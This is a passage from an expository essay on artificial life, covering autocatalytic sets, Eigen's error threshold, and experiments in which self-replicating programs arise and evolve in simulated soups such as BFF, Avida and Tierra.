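Two years later, Vasas and Szathmáry joined Kauffman and others to propose a solution in *Evolution before genes* (Vasas, Fernando and colleagues, 2012). A large network can contain several small self-sustaining cores, each of which a droplet either has or lacks. A rare uncatalysed reaction can start a new core, which then maintains itself and passes to the daughter droplets. The review *Origins of Life* (2017) compares these cores to genes and reports that droplets containing them did evolve in simulations.

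The cores make evolution possible, but only a limited amount of it. Ten cores that can each be present or absent allow 1,024 kinds of droplet, while a string of 100 letters with two possibilities each allows about 10<sup>30</sup> sequences. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) uses the term "unlimited heredity" for what template copying provides and mixtures lack. An autocatalytic set could plausibly take a simulated chemistry through the first stage and some way into the second. For the third stage, it would probably have to produce something that copies strings.

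### The error threshold

Strings can carry far more information than mixtures, but only if they copy accurately enough. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a string can be before copying errors destroy it:

maximum length ≈ ln(σ) / *u*

Here *u* is the probability of miscopying any one unit, such as a letter, each time the string copies itself. The best string's advantage, σ, is how many times faster it copies than the average of its competitors, and ln is the natural logarithm.

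A string of length *L* copies without error with probability (1 − *u*)<sup>*L*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*uL*</sup> when *u* is small. The best string copies σ times as fast as the others, but only its accurate copies help it persist. It therefore persists only if σe<sup>−*uL*</sup> is greater than 1, which gives Eigen's formula, *L* < ln(σ)/*u*. For σ = 10 and *u* = 0.01, ln(10) is about 2.3, so the maximum length is about 230 units.

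| Length | Copies without error | Perfect copies for each copy of an average competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 230 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 300 | 5% | 0.5 |

At 300 units, the best string disappears among its own mutants even though it still copies ten times as fast as its rivals. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. But accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, which a short string may not be able to encode. Early life therefore seems to have needed long genes before it could copy accurately enough to maintain them.

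The formula assumes that one string is best and that every error in it is harmful. If half of the errors made no difference, the maximum would double to about 460. Eigen and Peter Schuster also suggested that several short replicators could share the information, each helping the next copy itself in a closed loop called a hypercycle. Hypercycles are vulnerable to parasites, which get help from one member without helping another.

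A programmer who writes the copying routine can set the error rate *u* low. If copying has to arise by itself, *u* depends on how the first replicators copy themselves, and it may be far too high for long ones to survive.

### Which properties matter

Theorists have listed the properties a simulated chemistry should have. *RBN-World* (Faulconbridge, 2011) compares two of these lists and adds further properties. Nobody has proved that a chemistry with these properties will keep evolving. Most of the case for them comes from real chemistry and from simulations that stalled.

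The requirement with the strongest theoretical support is that reactions be expressive, meaning that molecules can do a wide range of things to other molecules. Von Neumann's argument depends on a constructor that can build anything the tape describes. Molecules also need to be able to grow without limit, or evolution will have only a finite number of them to try. The programmer must also choose how capable to make the basic parts. If they already do what organisms do, von Neumann warned, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". If they are as small as atoms, the simulation ends up modelling physics that has little to do with how organisms are organised.

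Expressive chemistries may be uncommon. Faulconbridge represented each molecule as a small network of on/off switches, and the network's behaviour determines what the molecule bonds with. He tested 200 variants of this chemistry, with 10,000 samples from each, for five basic behaviours such as building molecules, breaking them down and catalysis. Only 19 variants showed variation in all five. Those 19 passed only a test of simple reactions, and evolution would require much more.

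Conservation of material means that a reaction cannot create parts from nothing. Replicators then have to compete for parts, and the remains of one can become food for another. But a run can also end because the raw material is used up, as happened in the hat, so something has to break old molecules down.

This is one reason to make reactions consume energy and to supply that energy from outside. A closed chemistry settles into equilibrium, where nothing further happens on a large scale. A steady supply of energy can keep it active, and any organism that captures energy in a new way gains an advantage. Useless additions also consume energy, however, so the requirement could push evolution towards simplicity. Von Neumann's model did not include energy, and whether evolution can be sustained without it is an empirical question.

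Space matters because it keeps relatives together. In a well-mixed soup, a parasite that exploits a hypercycle can reach every member, and the population may collapse. Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg simulated hypercycles on a grid in 1991 and found that the hypercycles formed rotating spirals, which could keep out parasites that would destroy them in a mixed soup. Cell membranes have a similar effect, because a cell full of parasites dies without ruining its neighbours.

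The last property is heredity that can itself evolve. Barricelli's game-playing organisms used a fixed rule to translate certain numbers into moves, so evolution could change their strategies but not how the numbers encoded them. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he suggested letting organisms build structures such as membranes, and expected a kind of "genetic language" to emerge along with these structures. In von Neumann's design, the tape describes the constructor that reads it, so a mutation can in principle change how later generations interpret their tapes. Most such mutations would be fatal, and it is not obvious how often this ability would help. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, regard the specific benefits of von Neumann's design as a largely open question.

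Molecules of unlimited size, energy accounting and three-dimensional space each make reactions slower to simulate, so a simulation with all of these properties gets through fewer generations in the same computing time.

### Can a program with fixed rules keep producing novelty?

Some people think that no choice of chemistry will help because computers are finite. A computer with *n* bits of memory has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If it runs a deterministic program without outside input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever.

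That is true but has no practical importance. One kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> states. A computer visiting a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang would have seen fewer than 10<sup>36</sup> of them, so a simulation that stops producing novelty after a week has not run out of states.

In one sense, fixed rules already contain everything that will ever happen in a simulation, but that doesn't mean anyone can know the outcome in advance. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when the only way to find its result is to carry out the steps. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) argues that even very simple rules often behave like this, and that they give adaptive evolution its raw material. He thinks natural selection alone does not explain the variety of living forms, but that theory can show such variety is inevitable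 when selection acts on irreducible computation. He calls the study of such systems "ruliobiology" and presents it as an abstract framework, not a model of any particular organism.

Wolfram's account is good evidence that simple fixed rules can produce complex results, but it doesn't go far towards explaining intelligence. In the minimal 2024 model from which he developed these ideas, the program mutates the rule of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update according to their neighbours) and keeps the mutation if the resulting pattern lasts at least as long as the previous one before dying out. The programmer supplies the copying and the fitness function, so the model skips the first stage. It shows that selection can find elaborate shapes, though these shapes need not do anything complex.

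In 2017, Alyssa Adams, Hector Zenil, Paul Davies and Sara Walker proposed an exact definition of open-endedness for finite systems. They divided a small cellular automaton into an organism and its environment. An isolated organism of *n* on/off cells with a fixed rule must repeat itself within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. They call an organism's evolution unbounded if it continues for longer than that without repeating, and innovative if no isolated organism with a fixed rule could have the same history. Both happened in their simulations. Letting the organism's rule depend on its own state and that of its environment worked best as the systems grew. So part of a finite, rule-governed world can be open-ended in this sense even though the whole is not. The standard is quite low, however, because a long history without repetition need not contain anything complex.

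Santiago Hernández-Orozco, Francisco Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018) set a higher standard, that the complexity of well-adapted states must keep growing. They used measures of complexity that give random noise a low score, and considered idealised computers with unlimited memory. They proved that if a general procedure can predict when the system will be well adapted, there is a strict limit on how far complexity can grow stably. Open-ended evolution must therefore be undecidable, meaning that no such procedure exists. Many simple programs have undecidable behaviour, so the theorem does not rule out open-ended evolution in software. It does suggest that nobody will be able to prove in advance how far a promising chemistry will get.

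### Do organisms do what no algorithm can?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen made a more radical objection in *Life Itself* (1991), arguing that no computer could fully simulate a system that is "closed to efficient causation". Such a system makes the components that carry out its own processes, including the ones that make and repair other components. Organisms do this, whereas a machine's parts are made by something outside it, such as a factory.

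The circle Rosen described is real, but it seems to be computable. A RAF has something like it, since the set makes its own catalysts or gets them from its food, and an ordinary program can simulate one. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's closure itself in the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions that Walter Fontana had earlier used to build an artificial chemistry. Rosen's defenders can reply that this leaves out something he meant, but they then need to specify what is missing.

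In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman argue that algorithms alone cannot achieve general AI. An organism has to keep itself alive, so it has goals of its own, and objects matter to it as opportunities or obstacles, which they call affordances. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Nobody can list all its uses, and one use does not follow logically from another. They argue that an algorithm works within possibilities that someone defined beforehand, so it cannot discover truly new affordances.

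Computationalists reply that a programmer who defines the elementary moves of a world has not listed everything that can happen in it. The physical laws that atoms follow contain no reference to screwdrivers or fishing, yet people, who are made of atoms, invented the fishing spear. If a computer can simulate those laws as accurately as the brain's behaviour requires, with random numbers where the physics is random, then it can simulate the inventor too. Anyone who denies this has to identify a physical process that matters to organisms' behaviour and that no computer can approximate, and the difficulty of listing a screwdriver's uses does not identify one. A simulated mathematician's proof would also be a real proof, so the objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet does not count against general AI, which is judged by what a system can do.

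Roli and colleagues' argument is stronger against designs in which the programmer fixes an organism's senses, its possible actions and the meaning of its genes. A chemistry in which organisms build their own senses from the same molecules as everything else avoids much of that restriction.

The computationalist reply covers only accurate simulations of real physics, and an artificial chemistry gives up that accuracy for speed. Many invented chemistries can carry out any computation, so in principle they can contain minds, but perhaps only if they start from arrangements as improbable as von Neumann's self-reproducing pattern of 200,000 squares.

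## Replicators that arise from random programs

A program that only copies itself can be far simpler than von Neumann's pattern. Since about 1990, researchers have filled simulated worlds with random programs, with no fitness function, and watched for one that starts to copy itself. How often this happens depends mostly on the programming language.

### Early soups

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes some early attempts. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues published the first experiments with Coreworld in 1990. Coreworld's programs ran side by side in one shared memory, where they could overwrite one another, and each instruction used energy from a local supply. A two-instruction replicator often took over. When the experimenters added a more complex replicator by hand, it failed to spread, and copying errors eventually drove it extinct. Eigen's error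 threshold predicts this kind of failure, but the result doesn't prove that the threshold caused it.

In 1996, A. N. Pargellis used a system called Amoeba to measure how often replicators arise in a given language. Some were present among the initial random programs, and others came from mutations in programs that copied themselves imperfectly. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza found replicators by random search among Lisp programs and then evolved them further.

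### Soups of functions

In *Functional Self-organization in Complex Systems*, Fontana (1990) used mathematical functions as molecules. The functions take other functions as input, as in the lambda calculus, so when two meet, one acts on the other to produce a third. The new function joins the soup, both parents stay, and a randomly chosen function disappears, which keeps the total at about 1,000.

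The simplest replicator in this world is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, so one identity function acting on another produces a third. Fontana's soups went through long periods in which many different functions maintained one another, but he found that chance fluctuations eventually ended these periods. They left a single type of replicator, a mixture of functions that no longer reacted, or a set in which any one member could regenerate all the others. When he banned copying, the functions formed families that produced one another, much like Kauffman's autocatalytic sets, and the soup stayed more diverse. *What would be conserved if "the tape were played twice"?* (Fontana and Buss, 1994) reports the same contrast.

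The takeover is less certain than it once seemed. Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, ran the original code of Fontana and Buss 1,000 times with copying allowed. Many runs ended with only a few kinds of function, but others kept tens or hundreds. Some of these communities survived even when the experimenters replaced 90% of their members with the identity function. The identity function returns any function *f* it acts on, but *f* acting on the identity function can produce something else, so new functions keep appearing.

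Mathis and colleagues also tested whether such communities could join into larger ones, which Barricelli thought was essential for complexity to grow. In 455 trials, they put two stable communities from runs without copying into one soup. Both communities lost their structure in about 68% of trials, one displaced the other in 27%, and they coexisted in 5%.

These soups create and delete functions without conserving material. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (Kruszewski and Mikolov, 2021) describes a chemistry that does conserve it. Its molecules consist of three operators from mathematical logic. I passes on its input, K keeps one of two inputs and drops the other, and S uses one of its inputs twice. To conserve material, K releases the dropped input into the soup, and S can act only if the soup already contains a spare copy of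 the input it uses twice, so the spare copy serves as food.

Kruszewski and Mikolov started with a million separate operators, with equal numbers of each kind. The operators joined at random and soon formed a great variety of molecules, one of which reproduced. It took in three copies of a piece made of six operators, built a second copy of itself from two of them and broke down the third. But such pieces were rare and other structures competed for material, so the replicator died out after about 200 units of time. It reappeared at about 400, reproduced twice and disappeared again. Kruszewski and Mikolov speculate that in a larger soup it would recover from shortages.

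### How rare are replicators?

Organisms in Avida are programs built from a set of 26 instructions. Runs are usually seeded with a handwritten replicator because Avida's designers assumed that nobody would find one by chance. A typical handwritten replicator is 15 instructions long. If it were the only replicator of that length, a thousand processors that each tested a million programs per second would need about 50,000 years to find it.

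Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 that replicate, or one in 17 million. This is roughly the chance of typing five particular letters in a row at random. Replicators are much more common than they would be if all 15 instructions had to be exactly right, because most positions can hold almost anything, or can vary together in many ways.

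In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all 209 billion programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 replicate, or about one in 230 million, and no shorter program does.

These numbers apply to only one language. All 914 replicators use three instructions that Avida supplies for self-replication, which set aside memory for an offspring, copy an instruction into it, and split the offspring off. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) point out in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* that the frequency of replicators depends on the instruction set, and that Avida's standard set has changed since 1993. Because the searches tested each program alone, they show how many replicators a language contains, but not whether interacting random programs would produce one and let it spread.

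### A soup of 64-byte programs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied that question with BFF, a language they adapted from Brainfuck, a minimal programming language with eight commands. A BFF program is a tape of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest can only be data. Two movable markers, called heads, point to positions on the tape.

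| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | move the first head one position left or right |
| `{` and `}` | move the second head one position left or right |
| `-` and `+` | subtract 1 from the byte at the first head, or add 1 to it |
| `.` | copy the byte at the first head to the position of the second |
| `,` | copy the byte at the second head to the position of the first |
| `[` | if the byte at the first head is zero, jump forward to the matching `]` |
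| `]` | if the byte at the first head is not zero, jump back to the matching `[` |

The language has no input or output. Instructions and data share the same tape, so a program can rewrite itself or any other program on that tape.

The soup consists of 2<sup>17</sup> tapes, or 131,072, all filled with random bytes. In each round, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call an epoch, the computer draws tapes in random pairs and puts each pair through three steps:

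1. It joins the two tapes end to end into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined tape as a single program, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters.
3. It splits the tape in the middle and returns both halves to the soup, with whatever changes they now contain.

In most experiments, a few bytes also mutate at random. No tape enters or leaves the soup, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others. Selection is implicit, because tapes that copy themselves over their partners become common.

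### One replicator at work

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a replicator from one of their runs and removed the bytes that did nothing. The resulting tape starts with `[[{.>]-]`, which is built around the loop `[{.>]`. The last eight bytes are the same characters in reverse order, so the whole tape is a palindrome.

Suppose this tape forms the left half of a joined tape, with positions numbered from 0 to 127. Both heads start at position 0. The instruction `{` moves the second head one step left, which wraps it around to position 127. Next, `.` copies the byte at position 0 to position 127. Then `>` moves the first head to position 1, and because the byte there is not zero, `]` sends the program back to repeat the loop.

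| Time round the loop | Byte copied | From position | To position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 0 | 127 |
| 2 | `[` | 1 | 126 |
| 3 | `{` | 2 | 125 |
| 4 | `.` | 3 | 124 |
| 64 | `[` | 63 | 64 |

After 64 rounds the right half contains the whole program backwards, and since the program is a palindrome, the backward copy is identical to the original. The loop keeps running, but from then on it copies each byte back to where it came from, so nothing changes. The other tape's contents don't matter, because the replicator overwrites them before reading them.

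When the first head reaches a zero, the inner loop ends. The minus sign then changes the zero to 255, and the outer bracket starts the loop again.

This works only when the replicator is in the left half. If it is in the right half, the other tape's code runs first and may destroy it. A new replicator can therefore easily be destroyed before it makes any copies.

### Detecting a takeover

Nobody can read through 131,072 tapes after every epoch, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues needed a single number that would reveal a takeover. They called it high-order entropy:

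high-order entropy = Shannon entropy per byte − shortest description per byte

The Shannon entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs. It is 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common and zero if the soup contains only one value. The shortest description is the length of the smallest program that could print the entire soup. No general method can calculate this, so they approximated it with the soup's size after ordinary file compression. The difference between the two terms measures how much of the soup's regularity comes from the arrangement of the bytes.

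| Soup | Shannon entropy | Compressed size | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nothing but zeros | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Copies of one tape with 64 different bytes | 6 | about 0 | about 6 |

All values are in bits per byte. A soup full of copies scores high, while a soup of random or uniform bytes scores near zero. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared runs by checking for a value of at least 1. This threshold shows when replicators have spread, but not when the first one appeared.

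To find that moment in one run, they attached a label to every byte, recording where and when it had entered the soup. Copying a byte also copied its label. The soup began with about 8 million different labels. In a run without a takeover, accidental copying slowly reduces the number of different labels to about 3 million, where it stays. In this run the number dropped suddenly, and a few labels became dominant. The first replicator had appeared by epoch 2,355, but it could not tolerate zeros. Zeros then spread through the soup before a new family of replicators took over.

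### What happened in 1,000 runs

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with the same settings. Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of them, sometimes almost at once and sometimes after thousands of epochs. More mutation made takeovers faster, but takeovers were about as common with no mutation. The team compared four sets of 1,000 runs to see whether replicators had been present from the start.

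| Start | Mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | yes | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random, with a fixed pattern of pairing | no | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one known replicator | yes | 128 | 22% |

A replicator has enough time to take over a well-mixed soup in 128 epochs. If its numbers doubled every epoch, it would fill all 2<sup>17</sup> tapes in 17 epochs. But only three of 1,000 short runs had a takeover. If replicators present at the start take over 22% of the time, as the known one did, about 14 of the 1,000 soups started with one. That is roughly one replicator per 10 million random tapes, though an estimate based on three takeovers is very uncertain.

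Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. This must be true in the runs without mutation, since nothing else could change a tape. But it doesn't show that interaction is a good way to find replicators, because even a poor search method may succeed with enough attempts. Over 16,000 epochs, 131,072 tapes have about two billion opportunities to turn into something new. A fair comparison of search methods has to count how many programs each one examines.

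### Other languages

Replicators also arose in languages not designed for the experiment. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues simulated the Z80, a commercial microprocessor from the 1970s, and used it to run 16-byte programs on a grid. Neighbouring programs joined, ran for 256 steps and separated again. The Z80 has a stack, an area of memory where a program can store values one after another. In this set-up the stack began at the right-hand end of the joined pair, so a program in the left half that repeatedly stored values on it wrote them into its neighbour. The first replicators copied themselves this way, and several variants often coexisted. Later, replicators that used the Z80's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually displaced them.

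The team also tried a version of Forth, another stack-based language. In this version, a single byte can be a replicator, and replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all runs. More elaborate replicators that copied whole tapes soon developed from the single byte.

They found no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant with a replicator of only 25 bytes, but no replicators arose in that either, even after billions of executions. Both versions could sustain replicators, since a handwritten one often took over quickly when they put it into the soup.

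Kruszewski and Mikolov argued that a chemistry like theirs can contain replicators only if it is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough memory. SUBLEQ is Turing-complete, so Turing-completeness is clearly not enough to make replicators arise. If all 25 bytes of the shorter replicator had to be exactly right, a random string would match it about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. Other replicators must exist, but apparently far too few for one to be likely to turn up by chance.

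SUBLEQ also lacks a copy instruction. In BFF, a single `.` or `,` copies a byte, so even programs that don't replicate gradually change which bytes are common. The SUBLEQ soups stayed almost completely random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest replicator largely determines whether one arises, but they have no general theory to predict this for a new language.

### Comparing the soup with random sampling

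Two years later, several Google researchers tested whether interaction had been as important as it seemed (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026, *BFF*). They included Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas from the original team. They could now test for replication directly instead of waiting for a takeover. The test joins a program to random noise, runs the pair, joins the resulting copy to fresh noise, and repeats this for five generations in nine separate lines. It then compares the nine final tapes and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes come through consistently.

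Knierim and colleagues used this test to count how many programs each method examined, on average, before the first replicator appeared. They worked mainly in a BFF dialect with only one copying instruction, which also moves the reading head. Their counts therefore don't apply exactly to the earlier runs, though they report very similar results in other dialects.

The first replicator in the soup appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. Each interaction can change two programs, so this counts as 5 million programs tested. The alternative methods generated random tapes, without any interaction, until one passed the test.

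| Method | Programs tested before the first replicator | Compared with the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5,000,000 | |
| Random tapes, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 | 5.8 times as many |
| Random tapes, bytes as common as in soups shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 2.9 times fewer |
| Random tapes, about half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 | 11 times fewer |
| The same, but with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 53 times fewer |

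The number 64 helps because each tape is 64 bytes long. In this dialect, bytes on the tape can set where the heads start, and two heads 64 positions apart point to matching places in the two halves.

Knierim and colleagues describe the last three methods as roughly 3, 10 and 25 times more efficient than the soup. The first two factors agree with their counts, but by the same measure the third should be 53 (5 million divided by 94,000), about twice what they state. They may have divided the 2.5 million interactions by 94,000 instead, which gives about 27.

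Making every tape from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so they also tested slower methods, which kept most of each tape and mutated a small fraction of its bytes at every step. An interaction in the soup changes about one byte in 100 at first, and this rises to one in 50 before a takeover. The next table gives the average number of programs tested at those two rates, in millions, compared with the 5 million the soup needed.

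| Source of the new bytes | 1 byte in 100 changes | 1 byte in 50 changes |
|---|---|---|
| All bytes equally likely | 440 | 200 |
| As common as in soups shortly before a takeover | 19 | 10 |
| About half instructions | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| The same, with 64 added | 0.99 | 0.52 |

At similar rates of change, the soup outperformed uniform mutation by a factor of 40 to 90, and mutation that used the soup's own byte frequencies by a factor of two to four. It did worse only than hand-designed distributions. Those were built using the facts that instructions are useful and tapes are 64 bytes long, while the soup has to reach a useful mixture of bytes without that help.

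Still, this knowledge is a simple guess that anyone familiar with the language could make, and it was enough to outperform the soup. Knierim and colleagues are right that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way of finding replicators. They still believe that living things benefit greatly from exchanging genes, but they no longer think BFF is a good model of that exchange.

They also tested whether replicators form by the gradual assembly of smaller pieces. That would resemble Barricelli's symbiogenesis, and would suggest that the soup could keep building larger things in the same way. They recorded a merger each time a program copied neighbouring bytes that had never been copied together before. Mergers can build on earlier mergers, so they form a family tree. In some runs, they cancelled any interaction that would have made this tree too deep or combined too many different pieces.

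Replicators still appeared, and only the strictest limits delayed them much. Even when the experimenters blocked all copying, so that programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting 1, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs. So the first replicators in BFF can form without smaller pieces that programs have already copied. Blocking mergers, however, did stop replicators from taking over.

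Interaction is still essential to everything that happens after the first replicator appears. Random sampling can produce many replicators, but none will multiply, because each tape stays separate. An engineer who only wants a first replicator can find one by sampling random programs and then place it in a soup.

### From copying to evolution

These experiments show that replicators are common in some languages. In BFF, roughly one random program in 10 to 30 million is a replicator. In such languages, a small soup can complete the first stage with no fitness function and no handwritten ancestor. But the experimenters chose languages that make this stage short. BFF has instructions that copy a byte, the computer executes every instruction perfectly, and the boundary between tapes is fixed. For that reason, Bedau and colleagues would not count this as the transition to life.

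*Self-replication and Computational Universality* similarly argues that replicators like these mostly only copy, while the system that runs them does the construction. In von Neumann's terms, they have a copier and a description but no constructor of their own. This is why they can be so short, and why we can learn little from their existence about how often a machine like von Neumann's would arise.

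The soups also enter the second stage. BFF replicators that could handle zeros replaced one that could not, and on the Z80 better copying methods displaced worse ones. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged BFF programs on a grid, where each could interact only with nearby programs, replicators spread outwards as a wave and different variants could coexist more easily.

In another experiment, Forth programs shared one long tape of 65,536 bytes, and working replicators usually appeared within about a minute. Many had a long nonworking section in front of a short working one. The computer started execution at random places, and starting in the middle of the working section usually caused an error. The extra bytes probably protected the replicators from this, but they also made copying less efficient.

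All of these improvements make copying faster or more reliable. Nothing else helps a program in such a soup, and a BFF tape can never grow beyond 64 bytes. On the long Forth tape, replicators continued to change but stayed broadly similar, and some very short ones hardly changed at all. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call their evidence for more complex dynamics after the takeover anecdotal. Programs can also be rewarded for solving problems, as in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), where copying and problem-solving arose together from random programs.

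How far evolution goes may also depend on which replicator comes first. C G and colleagues found that their 914 Avida replicators belong to two classes that copy themselves differently, and that every series of single mutations from one class to the other passes through programs that can't replicate. They let each replicator evolve separately in a world that rewarded simple logical operations. Nearly all became better at reproducing, but only members of one class evolved any of the rewarded abilities.

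When all 914 replicators competed in the same world, three of the fastest founded the surviving population in 131 of 200 runs, and all three belonged to the class that could evolve further. C G and colleagues point out that the fastest replicator could just as well have been one that couldn't evolve much further. If replicators are common, the fastest will probably win whether or not it can evolve much, but if they are rare, the outcome depends on which one appears first.

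## Programs that start with a replicator or are rewarded for computing

In soups such as BFF, replicators get better at copying and then change little. Experimenters have tried two ways to get more evolution. Some write a replicator by hand, in a language designed to evolve well, and leave selection implicit. Others set a problem and give the programs that solve it more chances to reproduce.

### A memory full of programs

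In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray proposed "engineering over the early history of life". He hoped to repeat the Cambrian explosion rather than the origin of life. During the Cambrian explosion, dozens of new animal body plans appeared in a geologically short time. Ray's world, Tierra, is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies its own stretch of memory, which other programs can read and run but can't write to.

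Ray thought evolution would fail in ordinary machine code, because almost any change to such code produces a program that doesn't work. One reason is that a jump instruction normally contains an exact address, so inserting a single instruction can send later jumps to the wrong place. Jumps in Tierra use labels, called templates, instead of addresses, and the labels are matched much as molecules in a cell find one another by matching shapes. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve only to form labels. A jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest complementary label, 1110, in memory.

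Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, of which 48 are parts of labels. It reproduces in five steps:

1. It searches for the labels at its beginning (1111) and its end (1110).
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its own length.
3. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying procedure, which has the label 1100, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time.
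5. It releases the daughter, which receives its own share of processor time.

The first replication takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 programs fill 80% of the memory, and a routine called the reaper begins to remove them from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so it generally removes older programs first, but errors in execution move a program towards the front. Random bits flip in memory and during copying, and instructions occasionally give slightly wrong results. Selection comes from competition for memory and processor time rather than from a fitness function.

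### Parasites and cheaters

A single flipped bit can produce a parasite from the ancestor. If the third symbol in the label of the copying procedure changes from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1110, which marks the end of a program. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its daughter has no copying procedure. When the daughter looks for one, the search continues into the surrounding memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, and the daughter runs a neighbour's copying procedure if the search reaches one.

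Where the rules favour small programs, the parasite reproduces faster than its host. If parasites become too common, many have no host within reach. These accumulate errors and die, and the hosts recover. Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey. Other programs evolved in response to the parasites and to one another.

| Program | Length in instructions | What it does |
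|---|---|---|
| Resistant host | 79 | Reproduces among 45-instruction parasites, which soon die out |
| New parasite | 51 | Survives beside a resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Captures the processor of a parasite that runs its code, and uses it to copy itself |
| Social program | 61 | Reproduces only beside similar programs, which pass execution back and forth |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between two social programs and captures the processor during the handover |

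Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. A program could rely on finding a similar neighbour only in such a population, so social programs evolved there, followed by cheaters that exploited them. Parasites could also preserve diversity. Ray assembled a community of hosts of 20 sizes, and only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

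Ray took this as a case for implicit selection. Programs that must copy themselves evolve ways to exploit one another, and each new way changes what makes the other programs fit. He thought a fitness function written by an experimenter could "never be as creative as natural selection".

However, most of the programs did not become more complicated, although the relationships between them did. Much of their evolution consisted of losing code. The parasite lost nearly half of the ancestor's code, and the social programs shortened their labels from four symbols to three. In later runs that favoured small programs, full replicators shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22 overnight.

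### Where Tierra stopped

Short programs have an advantage if every program gets the same amount of processor time. Ray could remove this advantage by giving each program time in proportion to its length. In his longest runs of this kind, which executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, the most common programs stayed about 80 instructions long for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Periods of stability and rapid change followed, but the programs did not settle at much larger sizes.

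Two populations died soon after their most common programs grew from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, at about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At one flipped bit per 1,000 instructions, a program of 1,400 instructions copies itself perfectly only about a quarter of the time. This looks like Eigen's error threshold, and Ray also suspected that the programs had accumulated too many mutations to survive.

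Length is also a poor measure of complexity. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, but their length doesn't show that they could do anything new. Researchers have since developed statistics of evolutionary activity to detect new adaptations more directly.

Some years later, Ray wrote in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". He thought the ecological community arguably became more complex before then, but that individual programs generally did not.

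He was certain that a larger memory alone would not solve the problem. Complexity on Earth had increased in a few major transitions, and he considered the change from single cells to bodies with many types of cell the most productive. In network Tierra, he tried to imitate this change with programs that run several threads at once, with different processors executing parts of the same program at the same time. Each thread represents a cell, and two threads count as different cell types if they execute different instructions.

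Network Tierra ran in the background on many connected computers and paused on any computer that someone was using, so the available processor time varied from place to place and from hour to hour. Ray's new ancestor had two reproductive cells, which each copied half of the program, and eight sensory cells. Each sensory cell collected data about a different computer, and together they chose where to send the daughter.

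In the descendants, the sensory cells had split into two groups that performed different parts of this task, so the number of cell types rose from two to three. Ray called this a first indication that network Tierra could produce the kind of complexity behind the Cambrian explosion. It was a small step, because evolution added no new task and only divided one that Ray had written into the ancestor. He reported no fourth cell type. Differentiation persisted only where moving to another computer gave programs a real advantage.

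Ray hoped that digital evolution might eventually lead to AI. He wrote that the method would be a spectacular success if it came within several powers of ten of what evolution has done with molecules, but unattractive if it fell ten powers of ten short. He knew of no evidence that favoured either outcome.

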